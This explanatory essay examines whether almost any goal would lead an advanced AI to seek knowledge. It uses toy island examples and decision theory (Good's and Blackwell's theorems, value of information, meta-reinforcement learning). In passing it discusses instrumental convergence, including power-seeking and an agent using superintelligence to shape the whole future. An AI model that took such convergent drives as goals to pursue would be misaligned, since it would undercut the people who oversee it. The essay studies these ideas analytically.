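# Whether almost every realistic goal gives an advanced AI reason to acquire knowledge

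## The argument and its premises

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims will have reason to pursue some of the same means, because those means are useful for almost any aim. Writers on AI safety have proposed several such means for advanced AI systems, including staying in operation, acquiring resources and acquiring knowledge. The proposal about knowledge can mean several things, and the evidence supports some of them better than others, even though the proposal sounds almost obvious.

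Three machines land separately on an island that none of them has a map of. The first exists to count the grains of sand on the beaches, the second to calculate decimal places of pi for as long as it can, and the third to make as many paperclips as possible. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), uses goals like these to illustrate how little an artificial mind need have in common with a human one. The three goals are also very different from each other, yet each machine would probably do best to begin by exploring the island. The sand counter has to find the beaches and learn how far up them the tide comes. The pi calculator needs power for its processors, so it has to find out whether there is a river it could dam. The paperclip maker has to find iron ore and something to smelt it with. All three also need to learn where the bogs are so that they don't walk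 into one.

Paperclips are the third machine's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. A map of the island is an instrumental goal, which it pursues because a map helps it get paperclips. Climbing the nearest hill to see the terrain is exploration, which means acting in order to learn while giving up some immediate gain. Whether the climb is worthwhile depends on the value of information, which is the gain an agent can expect, by the standard of its own goal, from learning something before it acts.

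Suppose, for example, that the ore lies under one of two valleys, each equally likely, and digging in the wrong one wastes four days. A machine that picks a valley at random loses two days on average. If climbing the hill takes half a day and the view would show which valley is right, the machine should climb, which saves a day and a half on average. Now suppose the machine had been 90% sure when it landed that the ore was in the northern valley. Going straight there would carry a one-in-ten chance of losing four days, or 0.4 days on average. That is less than the climb takes, so the machine should dig there without climbing.

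The two versions differ only in the machine's task prior, which is the probability distribution over tasks or environments that an agent expects to face, or that its developers trained it on. A goal distribution is an observer's probability distribution over the final goals an AI might have. Someone watching from a boat offshore who can see that a machine has landed, but doesn't know which one, needs a goal distribution that assigns probabilities to the goals involving sand, pi and paperclips.

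### Bostrom's thesis

The first thesis in Bostrom's paper, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. If so, an observer cannot infer a machine's goal from its intelligence. Bostrom saw three other ways to predict its behaviour. The observer may know what goal the designers intended and trust that they succeeded. If the machine copies a human mind, the observer may know which one. Failing both, the observer can work out which means would help achieve almost any goal.

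The last of these rests on what he named the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Stephen Omohundro had the idea before Bostrom, arguing in 2008 that advanced AI systems would show "basic drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. He pointed out that people have solid instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The term is still useful for a standing tendency to pursue a certain means across many situations, as long as it isn't taken to imply an urge.

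Bostrom expected many kinds of agent to seek cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions. For similar reasons, he wrote, "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". His positive case for information in particular is mostly that sentence and a footnote on how decision theorists measure the value of information.

Bostrom spends far more of the passage on qualifications. He says that some knowledge or rationality may be of no use to an agent, and gives an example from probability theory. An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never bets, or does not expect to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit it, loses little by leaving its beliefs uncorrected, and it saves the effort. An agent with reliable expert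 advice may also have little need for knowledge of its own. Learning takes time, storage and processing. Some final goals include being ignorant of certain facts, and an agent dealing with others can sometimes do better by not knowing something. He illustrates these limits with the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

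At the other extreme, he describes a special case in which an agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Cognitive enhancement could let such an agent shape the whole future to its liking, so it would value that enhancement very highly. Outside that case, he claims only that many agents will value many kinds of information, and that which kinds they value depends on their goals and situation. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, presents the idea with fewer qualifications. Its list of proposed convergent strategies includes learning about the world, carrying out relevant scientific investigations, and exploring possible designs before choosing the best one.

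### Five premises

Bostrom did not spell out all the steps needed to get from his moderate claim to the bolder claim that nearly every realistic goal gives an advanced AI reason to acquire knowledge. The argument below is reconstructed from several authors, none of whom states all five premises together.

1. How much an agent should explore, and in what way, depends on its prior.
2. The final goals that an advanced AI might really have are varied.
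3. The world in which agents pursue those goals has shared structure, so the same knowledge bears on many of them.
4. Knowledge usually costs less than it brings.
5. The agent counts gains that come later.

Therefore nearly all such agents will acquire knowledge.

Premise 1 is the difficulty that the rest of the argument has to overcome. A commenter on the forum post *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* describes it in terms of training by reward, saying that an agent will not learn to explore if it can master its environment without exploring. On this account, exploring is worthwhile only when several conditions hold together. The environment must hold surprises, but not so many that nothing learned stays useful. The agent must be able to turn what it learns into reward, remember what it found, and live long enough for the gains to make up for what it lost by exploring.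 The commenter gives examples (plants are never curious, the young are more curious than the old) but no measurements, so these conditions are best treated as plausible. The core of the premise doesn't depend on the biological examples, because the paperclip maker that was 90% sure of its valley already shows that the best policy changes with the prior.

The usual support for premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis, but it supports the premise only loosely. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and that it doesn't imply every combination would be easy to build in practice. The goals an AI might realistically have depend on how people build and train it. Bostrom does assert that simple goals, such as counting sand, would be easier to instil than human-like values, which, if true, widens the realistic range. If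 every developer instilled much the same goal, premise 2 would be false, but knowledge would be no less useful to the resulting machines. An observer would then have only one goal to check, whereas a wide variety of goals makes "nearly all" a demanding claim.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Arbital illustrates this premise with an explorer on a distant planet who comes across a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. She cannot tell what it is for, but she can be fairly sure that some intelligence built it, because moving matter and energy efficiently is useful for so many possible projects. The forum post *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence* offers a more general reason. Real problems share subtasks, so a method that handles a common subtask is useful again and again. According to the post, the "no-free-lunch" theorems do not undermine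 this, because they concern performance averaged over all possible tasks, which nobody faces in practice. Every problem-solving method does equally well on that average, since for each test that awards a point for a correct sum, there is a conceivable test that deducts one.

That reply is more about methods of thinking and the accumulation of power than about facts. It extends naturally to facts, since a fact such as the height of the tide can serve more than one purpose, just as a method such as arithmetic can. But the extension has to be checked case by case. The tide table that the sand counter needs may be useless to a pi calculator on high ground.

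Premise 4 is that the benefits of acquiring knowledge usually outweigh the drawbacks. Bostrom's remarks on time, storage and expert advice all count against it to some degree, so it needs the qualifier "usually". Arbital's plane ticket example shows why investigating should also be compared with other options, not just with doing nothing. Buying a ticket to San Francisco for $20,000 is better than staying at home if the trip matters enough, but it is a poor choice when someone else sells the ticket for $400. Similarly, an agent that does better by investigating than by doing nothing might do better still by asking someone who knows, or by starting the job and learning on the way.

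Learning takes time and effort before it brings any benefit, so the argument needs premise 5. Bostrom states a parallel condition for self-preservation, that an agent has an instrumental reason to be around later if its final goal "extends some way into the future". He notes in the same paper that an agent with a very high discount rate, which gives later rewards much less weight, might not invest in new technology. Similarly, an AI that cares only about the digits of pi it produces in the next ten minutes will never spend half a day learning.

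For any goal in the varied range described in premise 2, given shared structure, some knowledge about the world would improve the agent's decisions. By premise 4, that knowledge is usually worth what it takes to acquire. An agent that takes later gains into account will see them as its own reason to learn. The claim is that the priors advanced agents will actually have, in the world as it is, mostly make exploring worthwhile, which does not refute premise 1.

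Another, unstated assumption is that the agent lacks the knowledge in question and can work out that having it would help. Bostrom ties the second condition to intelligence, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its own instrumental reasons. This is why the argument concerns advanced AI. The argument applies least to an agent so advanced that it already knows what it needs, since such an agent fails the first condition.

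### Three strengths of the conclusion

"Knowledge is useful for nearly every goal" can mean that for nearly every goal there is *some* information that would help. On the island, this could be true even if the sand counter needs to know only about the tides, the pi calculator only about the river, and the paperclip maker only about the ore. The claim requires only that each agent is uncertain about something that bears on its choices and has a way of finding out.

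A stronger claim is that the *same* information, such as a map or the laws of physics, helps nearly every goal. Only premise 3 can establish this. The weaker claim does not imply it, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not mean that everyone has the same mother. The observer in the boat can predict from the weaker claim that the machine will investigate something, but needs the stronger claim to predict what it will investigate without knowing which machine it is.

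A third claim, unlike the first two, is about what agents will do. It holds that nearly every agent will acquire the knowledge. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws this distinction within Bostrom's own thesis. He separates "Goal Realization", on which certain values would help achieve a wide range of goals, from "Goal Pursuit", on which a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those values, and argues that the second is much harder to establish. His target is the argument that AI systems will seek power. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow doubts the thesis on different grounds, finding no general bias towards several of the means on Bostrom's list, including self-improvement. For knowledge, premises 4 and 5 concern the gap between helping and pursuing. An agent can have a use for a fact and still not seek it because finding out takes too long.

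The claim about pursuit does not depend on the claim about shared information, since the three machines might all investigate but look for different things. Nor does it require an AI to have a special drive to learn. Arbital likens assuming such a drive to concluding that everyone on an aeroplane enjoys buying tickets because they all have one. The passengers bought tickets to get somewhere, and an agent can likewise seek knowledge to serve another goal, without feeling curious. If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* treats that feeling as one of several ways to produce the same behaviour.

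### The agent's prior and the observer's distribution

The argument uses two probability distributions that are easy to confuse because both involve variety and uncertainty. The agent uses the task prior to make choices, while someone else uses the goal distribution to make predictions about the agent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models the second kind by supposing that an agent's goals are random, and he states explicitly that the randomness represents ignorance about the agent. The agent itself may still know its goals, as a paperclip maker knows that it wants paperclips.

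The machine's reason to climb the hill is separate from the observer's uncertainty about its goal, because either can change without the other. If the machine has a good map before it lands, it has less reason to climb, but the person in the boat is just as unsure what it wants. Telling that person that most machines of this make are sand counters changes the forecast but not what the machine does. Arbital makes a similar point with a tree. If a particular oak is precious to you, you will not cut it down for timber, even though most of the other goals you might have had would have given you a reason to.

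An agent with a single fixed goal gains nothing from facts that would help only with other goals, so the variety of goals across possible AI systems does not by itself give any one of them a reason to acquire general knowledge. Variety gives an agent such a reason only when it is part of the agent's own task prior, as it is for a system that expects to receive many different assignments. The comment under *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* describes a case from robotics in which trained networks never encountered exactly the same environment twice. They had to learn how their limbs behaved within each episode, so learning quickly was part of doing the task well.

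The two distributions can also differ within a single prediction. Suppose the observer has worked out that a look from the hill would serve all three machines, and has seen a geological survey placing the ore in the southern valley. The machine that lands is the paperclip maker, which is nine-tenths sure that the ore is in the north. The climb would save it four days of wasted digging, but by its own prior the climb is not worth the half day it would take, so it starts digging in the north.

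## When information is worth having

The paperclip maker went straight to digging because the climb would have taken more time than it could expect the view to save. If the view had been free, it would have had good reason to look. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how good the outcome is by the agent's own goal, and expected utility is the probability-weighted average of that number. Decision theorists have proved that an agent that always picks the act with the highest expected utility never expects to lose by taking free information before it acts. The proof is short and doesn't depend on what the goal is, but its assumptions are stronger than they look.

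Write *a* for an act, *s* for a possible state of the world, *u*(*a*, *s*) for the utility of doing *a* in state *s*, and *e* for a possible result of an observation. The value of information (VOI) is then

$$\text{VOI}=\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,u(a,s)\;-\;\max_a \sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

The part before the minus sign is the expected utility of observing and then taking the act that looks best given the result. The part after it is the expected utility of the act that looks best now.

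Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, illustrate this with two urns of marbles. A coin toss selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and an agent may bet on the colour. Betting wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, and not betting yields 0. Suppose that urn X holds only black marbles and urn Y only white ones. If the agent doesn't know which urn was selected, black has an even chance and the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the agent should bet. If it can find out first, it will bet if the urn is X and win 3, or decline if the urn is Y and get 0. That averages 1.5, so finding out is worth 0.5 to the agent.

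Knowing the urn is a perfect test of the colour in that version. It becomes an unreliable test if X holds eight black marbles and two white, and Y holds two black and eight white. The expected utilities are now these:

| | Urn X | Urn Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act for each urn | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

Without the test, the agent has to pick one row for both urns, and the better row averages 1. With the test, it can pick the better entry in each column, which averages 1.1, so the test is worth 0.1. If the urns were mixed seven to three, a bet on urn Y would have an expected utility of 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2. The agent would then bet no matter which urn the test revealed, so the test would be worth nothing.

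### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the general result in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that he was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus many more. The puzzle was why someone should bet using the probability based on more evidence, when both may be correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that an agent who uses the extra evidence can expect to do at least as well as one who doesn't. Frank Ramsey had sketched the same idea in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

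Good's theorem concerns a Bayesian agent, one that revises its probabilities by conditioning on what it observes. For such an agent, if it maximises expected utility, the value of free information is never negative. To see why, let *V*(*a*, *e*) be the expected utility of act *a* once the agent has seen result *e*. Before the agent looks, the expected utility of *a* is just the average of *V*(*a*, *e*) over the possible results. Let *a*\* be the act with the highest average, which is what the agent would do if it chose now. Whatever the result turns out to be, *a*\* is still available, so the best act after that result is at least as good as *a*\*. Averaging over the results gives

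$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a V(a,e)\;\ge\;\sum_e P(e)\,V(a^*,e)\;=\;\max_a \sum_e P(e)\,V(a,e)$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and the right side that of choosing now.

The two sides are equal if *a*\* remains a best act after every possible result. The gain is therefore strictly positive only if some possible result would change what the agent does, which is why the test on the seven-to-three urns is worthless. Good's theorem shows that free information never hurts, but it may well not help. The theorem doesn't settle how many goals a given piece of information would strictly help.

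The theorem also concerns expected value, so information can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case. With the eight-to-two urns, an agent that learns the marble came from Y will decline the bet, but one time in five the marble will be black and the agent will have missed a win of 3.

The theorem assumes that information is "free" in the sense that, besides carrying no fee, getting it leaves the world and the agent's options unchanged. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until it is needed, but lights it early to make sure it works, using it up. The theorem also assumes that the agent eventually chooses. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and always put off its decision. If it never refuses free information, it will never act.

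*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the formal requirements. The acts must not change the probabilities of the states, the agent must be consistent over time, and its prior must be a proper probability distribution that behaves well even over infinitely many possibilities. The last requirement is mostly a technicality, but an advanced AI might plausibly face cases where the first two fail.

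### Blackwell's theorem

Good compared looking with not looking, while the mathematician David Blackwell, in papers of 1951 and 1953, compared different ways of looking. He called any source of results an "experiment" if the probabilities of those results depend on the state of the world, so a view from a hill counts as one. One experiment is a garbled version of another if adding random noise to the second experiment's results would reproduce the first.

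Suppose the view points to the right valley 90% of the time on a clear day and 70% of the time on a hazy day. If we reverse the clear-day result at random in a quarter of cases, it is right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, the same as on the hazy day, so the hazy view is a garbling of the clear one. The noise must not depend on where the ore is. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) states this requirement as a single noise process that applies in every state. Without it the definition would be useless, because noise that varied with the ore's location could itself reveal that location.

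*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out Blackwell's theorem, under which three conditions are equivalent: (1) the hazy view is a garbling of the clear one; (2) an agent with the clear view can carry out any strategy it could carry out with the hazy one; and (3) every Bayesian agent, whatever its prior, utility function or decision, likes the clear view at least as much as the hazy one.

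If one signal is a garbled version of another, no agent can be worse off with the original. An agent with the original could always add the noise itself, by tossing coins, and then act as it would have on the garbled signal.

The more surprising converse is that if no agent ever prefers experiment B to experiment A, then B is a garbling of A. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this geometrically. For each experiment, collect all the patterns of behaviour that it makes possible, where a pattern gives the probability of each act in each state. If B allows a pattern that A does not, a flat surface separates that pattern from everything A allows, and the numbers that define the surface can serve as the stakes of a decision in which an agent does strictly better with B. So if no agent ever prefers B, A must allow every pattern that B does. One of these patterns is to announce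 each of B's results with the probability that B gives it in each state. An agent can therefore reproduce B using only A, which means that B is a garbling of A.

Good's theorem, in its standard setting, is the special case in which the noise removes all the information. Replacing every result of an experiment with a coin toss leaves no information, so having no information is a garbling of any experiment.

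Blackwell's ranking is the most general ranking of information that all goals share. Whenever B is not a garbling of A, B is strictly better than A for some prior and utility function, so any ranking that went further would be wrong for some agent. Accepting Blackwell's ranking concedes a lot to the case for acquiring knowledge, because the ranking holds for counting grains of sand, calculating pi and goals that nobody would ever build into an AI, without any assumption about how varied or realistic goals are.

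But Blackwell's ranking is only partial. Neither a survey of ore deposits nor a table of the tides is a garbled version of the other, so the theorem does not rank them, and the paperclip maker and the sand counter can disagree about which is better. The theorem ranks more detail above less from the same source, but it doesn't establish that nearly every agent should want the same body of knowledge.

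The unanimity also disappears when getting information requires giving something up. For any experiment, some agents gain nothing from it, either because they are already certain or because no result would change what they do. These agents will refuse the experiment if it takes any money, effort or computation, or if it causes any delay and they care only about the present. Blackwell's theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to exploration, which by definition requires giving something up.

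### When other agents react

Even free information can harm an agent if other agents respond to the fact that it has the information. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that in a game where moving first is an advantage, the second player does worse if they can see the first move.

Suppose two of the machines on the island find ten barrels of fuel. Each claims a number of barrels, and if the claims add up to more than ten, neither gets any. If neither sees the other's claim first, five each is a natural outcome. But if the pi calculator will see the paperclip maker's claim before making its own, and both know this, the paperclip maker can claim nine barrels, because the pi calculator can then do no better than claim the last one. The pi calculator would have been better off if its sensors had been switched off and the paperclip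 maker had known it.

*'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) shows that giving one player in a game more information can have almost any combination of effects: it may help both players, only the one who gets it, or only the other, or it may hurt both. The only exceptions are zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and even these are exceptions only under certain conditions.

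But the harm comes from the other side knowing that the agent has the information. If the pi calculator could look in secret, the paperclip maker would claim five barrels as before, and the pi calculator would lose nothing by looking. Good's theorem applies again once the other side's behaviour is fixed. An agent with rivals may therefore have reason to hide what it knows, or to avoid learning things when it can't hide that it knows them, but this reason applies only to particular facts and particular audiences.

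*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer 1971) describes another way public information can do harm. In its example, a community of identical people own corn and can trade it but cannot produce any. Next year each will have 200 units if conditions are good, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 units if they are bad. Announcing next year's conditions to everybody is worth nothing. Prices shift, but everyone ends up with the corn they already had, and expected utility is 9.537 with or without the announcement. But if only one person learned next year's conditions, that person could sell claims to corn under the conditions that won't occur and buy more claims to corn under those that will. That would raise the person's expected utility to 10.210, and speculating on the coming price change would raise it to 10.883.

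If people have different endowments and dislike risk, an early announcement is harmful. Suppose one farmer's land does well in wet years and another's does well in dry years. They can insure each other by agreeing to share next year's harvest, but once a reliable forecast is out, the farmer it favors has no reason to agree. Hirshleifer concluded that such a community would pay an outsider to withhold the forecast until trading was over. He added that this conclusion needs adjusting when people can produce as well as trade, because a forecast also helps them decide what to grow. *The Two Faces of Information* gives conditions under which the loss of insurance outweighs that kind of benefit, so that even free and precise public information is undesirable.

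None of this gives a single agent a reason to stay ignorant. Hirshleifer's example gives it a reason to learn, since private knowledge is so profitable that people may spend real resources acquiring it even when it doesn't benefit the community.

A predictor can also give an agent reason to refuse free information under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what choosing it would indicate about the world. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take a closed box alone or with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A good predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Skyrms adds the offer of a free look inside the closed box before the agent chooses. An agent following evidential decision theory would refuse, because after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and being an agent that does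 so is evidence that the closed box is empty. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem survives in causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it brings about.

Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem also fails under causal decision theory. In one of his cases, a psychologist has put a dollar into whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and she predicts such choices well. Someone then offers the agent a note that says where the dollar is and is 90% reliable. If the agent ignores the offer, it can expect to win the dollar. If it reads the note, it will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. Good's proof assumes that the value of choosing now equals the expected value of the best single act, as judged before choosing. That assumption fails here because, before deciding, the agent doesn't see either box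 as a sure dollar, yet it expects to choose the right one. The counterexample seems sound, but it requires a predictor who has modelled only the agent's uninformed choice, so it does little to limit where the theorem applies in practice.

### When the agent cannot trust its later self

An agent may differ importantly between gathering evidence and acting on it. Skyrms describes a prisoner about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also describes a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act available. Either would be wise to choose before the evidence comes in. Ulysses similarly expected the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe. He didn't regard this as learning, so he made sure that he couldn't act on that belief.

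Skyrms identifies the condition that is missing in the case of Ulysses. An agent regards a coming change of mind as learning if its present probability for a claim, given that it will later assign that claim a probability of 0.7, is also 0.7, and likewise for every other probability. If this condition is met and the agent expects to act well on its later beliefs, Good's theorem holds however the change comes about, even if it comes from thinking a problem over rather than from an observation. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) connects the theorem to AI alignment by rephrasing it as the claim that a Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself.

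An agent that expects others to deceive it can still listen without loss if it knows how unreliable each source is, because it can discount what it hears. It has reason to avoid a source only if it expects that source to fool it even though it knows better.

### When the decision rule is more cautious

Good assumed an agent that maximises expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a rule for agents that dislike risk more than expected utility theory allows. Such an agent values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by some function of its probability instead of the probability itself. A cautious agent might square the probability, so that a 90% chance of an improvement adds only 81% of its value.

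Suppose this agent can choose between a venture that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, and a safe option that pays 30. It values the venture at 0.9² × 100 = 81, so it takes the venture. Suppose it can first run a free test. With probability 0.8 the result is good and the venture is certain to succeed; otherwise the result is bad and the venture has an even chance of success. After a bad result, the agent values the venture at 0.5² × 100 = 25, so it switches to the safe 30. Testing therefore guarantees 30 and adds another 70 with probability 0.8, which the agent values in advance at 30 + 0.8² × 70 = 74.8. This is less than 81, so by its own measure the agent does better not to test. An expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent to the test, because it would value the venture at 50 even after a bad result and so take it either way.

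Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) attributes such cases to the risk of misleading evidence. In the example, half of the bad results would put the agent off a venture that was going to succeed. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the aim is to form accurate beliefs. Someone who finds that hard to accept could treat it as an argument against the caution. The agent's worry is that its later self would abandon the venture after a bad result. If it could commit itself to ignoring such a result, testing would do no harm, because it would leave the agent with the same 81.

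Another way to depart from Good's assumptions is to let an agent's beliefs be imprecise, so that a range of probabilities represents them. In Bradley and Steele's next urn example, the agent knows only that the two urns hold ten marbles each, and that ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white. However the marbles are divided, the chance of drawing black is exactly one half before the agent knows which urn the coin selected, so the bet is worth 1. Once the agent learns which urn it is, whether X or Y, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value of the bet anything from −1 to 3. An agent that always picks the option with the best worst case would then decline the bet and get 0. Foreseeing this, it would pay any amount less than 1 not to be told.

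Bradley and Steele regard paying to avoid free evidence as irrational, so they favour a decision rule that never requires it. The rule excludes an option only if some alternative is better according to every probability in the agent's range. It still permits the agent to pay to stay ignorant, but they note that no rule for imprecise beliefs can do better in this respect. Molinari's *Trust the Evidence* (2023) shows that rational agents with imprecise beliefs defer to their better-informed selves, even where Good's theorem fails. How much this matters for AI depends on whether advanced systems will follow rules of these kinds, which can't be determined from Good's theorem or Blackwell's.

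### When the goal concerns one's own ignorance

Schwarz adapts an example from Bradley and Steele in which a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography prefers the novel for its suspense. The reader is right to refuse a free plot summary, which would reveal the villain and make the biography the better choice. Bradley and Steele don't count the summary as free, because knowing the ending changes the utility of reading the novel. They say the same of being told about one's own surprise party.

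That reply protects the theorem by narrowing its scope. Schwarz traces the problem to Good's proof itself, which treats learning as conditioning on the answer alone. Someone who reads the summary learns who the villain is and also learns that they now know it, and the suspense depends on the second fact, which the proof omits. Schwarz adds that the omission isn't peculiar to novels, since in realistic cases finding something out always involves more than the answer. The omission is harmless when nothing the agent cares about depends on what it knows, as with the paperclip maker, whose output depends on where it digs.

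No theorem rules out an AI with a final goal that requires ignorance, but most such goals require ignorance of only a few facts. For example, someone who avoids learning the name of a novel's villain before reading it still needs to know when the bookshop closes to buy a copy.

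## Why the best amount of exploration depends on the prior

Good's theorem concerns a single choice where information is free. An exploring agent usually faces many choices in a row, and it gives up time or reward to learn. Whether exploring is worthwhile depends on what the agent expects to find and how long it will be able to use it. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, precisely defines the best possible compromise between learning more and using what the agent already knows, and that definition includes the agent's prior.

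### Planning over future beliefs

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward over the agent's lifetime, averaged over all the environments the agent thinks possible and weighted by their prior probability. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis et al., 2019) explains how an agent could find this policy in principle. The agent starts with a prior over how its actions change its situation and what rewards follow, updates that belief after every step, and treats the belief as part of its situation. Two robots on the same spot are in different situations if one knows the goal is to its left and the other has no idea where the goal is. An action can move a robot from one situation to the other just by changing what it believes.

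Write *V*ₖ(*s*, *b*) for the highest expected reward an agent can get with *k* steps left, in situation *s* and with belief *b*. Then

$$V_k(s,b)=\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_b\big[\,r+V_{k-1}(s',b')\,\big]$$

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ the next situation and *b*′ the updated belief. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be the best one if *b*′ will lead to much better choices later. As in Good's theorem, information that will not change any later choice counts for nothing. The agent therefore needs no separate bonus for curiosity, and on its last step it has no reason to explore at all.

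An agent can judge an experiment only by the results it thinks likely, and those depend on its prior. So the paperclip maker was right to climb the hill under one prior and to start digging under the other.

Zintgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent must reach a goal hidden in a shaded area. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the shaded cells systematically until it finds the goal. It has six attempts of 15 steps each, and from the second attempt onwards it does as well as an agent that knew the location from the start. An agent using a common shortcut guesses a location, walks straight there, and guesses again if the goal is somewhere else. It revisits cells and takes all six attempts to catch up. Neither agent has any reason to look outside the shaded area, because the prior gives the goal no chance of being there.

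In an example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing driver doesn't know how slippery the track is. The driver should accelerate and brake a few times to find out, even though this makes the first run slower. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that an agent with little time may do better to fall back on behaviour that works tolerably for every task. Earlier experience can also narrow the search. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* (Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has already learned to find its way around several buildings, so in a maze it only has to try out routes, not ways of moving its legs.

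"Optimal" here means optimal by the agent's own beliefs, as *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes explicit. A Bayes-optimal agent with a bad prior can do very badly. Computing the Bayes-optimal policy is also infeasible for all but the smallest problems, so most real agents can only approximate it.

### When it is best not to learn

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied which behaviours an agent should have from the start and which it should learn, a question they took from the nature–nurture debate in biology. They chose a problem small enough to analyse mathematically.

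The agent plays a two-armed slot machine for a lifetime of *T* pulls. One arm always pays 0. The other pays a varying amount around a mean *μ*, which is fixed within a lifetime but drawn anew for each one from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation *σ*ₚ. The second arm is therefore worse on average but better in some lifetimes.

The best policy depends on the spread *σ*ₚ, the noise *σ*ₗ, and the lifetime *T*. The spread measures how much the tasks differ from each other. The noise is the standard deviation of single payouts around *μ*, and it determines how many pulls the agent needs to get a good estimate.

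Suppose the agent tries the second arm *n* times, gets an average payout of *r̄*, and then commits to whichever arm looks better. Its estimate of *μ* is an average of the prior mean and the observed mean, weighted by how precise each is:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{-1/\sigma_p^2+n\,\bar r/\sigma_l^2}{1/\sigma_p^2+n/\sigma_l^2}$$

Its expected total reward is

$$-n+(T-n)\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mu\,P(\hat\mu>0\mid\mu)\big]$$

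The *n* trial pulls lose 1 each on average. Each later pull yields *μ* on average if the estimate is positive, and 0 otherwise because the agent returns to the safe arm.

Lange and Sprekeler computed the best *n* for many combinations of the three variables and found two regimes with a sharp boundary between them. In the first, the agent should explore and then choose. In the second, the best *n* is zero, so the agent should take the safe arm for its whole life. The first regime expands as the lifetime grows.

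The case without noise is simple enough to work out by hand, although Lange and Sprekeler do not do so and the following arithmetic is not theirs. A single pull then costs 1 on average and reveals *μ* exactly. For the remaining *T* − 1 pulls the agent can use the better arm, which gives it an expected reward per pull of

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\mu,0)]=\sigma_p\,\varphi(1/\sigma_p)-\Phi(-1/\sigma_p)$$

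where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Exploring pays if *T* − 1 times this amount is more than 1.

| Spread of tasks (*σ*ₚ) | Chance that the second arm is better | Expected reward per later pull | Shortest lifetime in which exploring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 4 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 14 pulls |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 237 pulls |

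Halving the spread of the agent's prior over the possible machines from 2 to 1 makes the necessary lifetime three and a half times as long, and halving the spread again makes it about 17 times as long. Only the spread changes from row to row, while the agent's goal, its intelligence and what it gives up to run the experiment stay the same.

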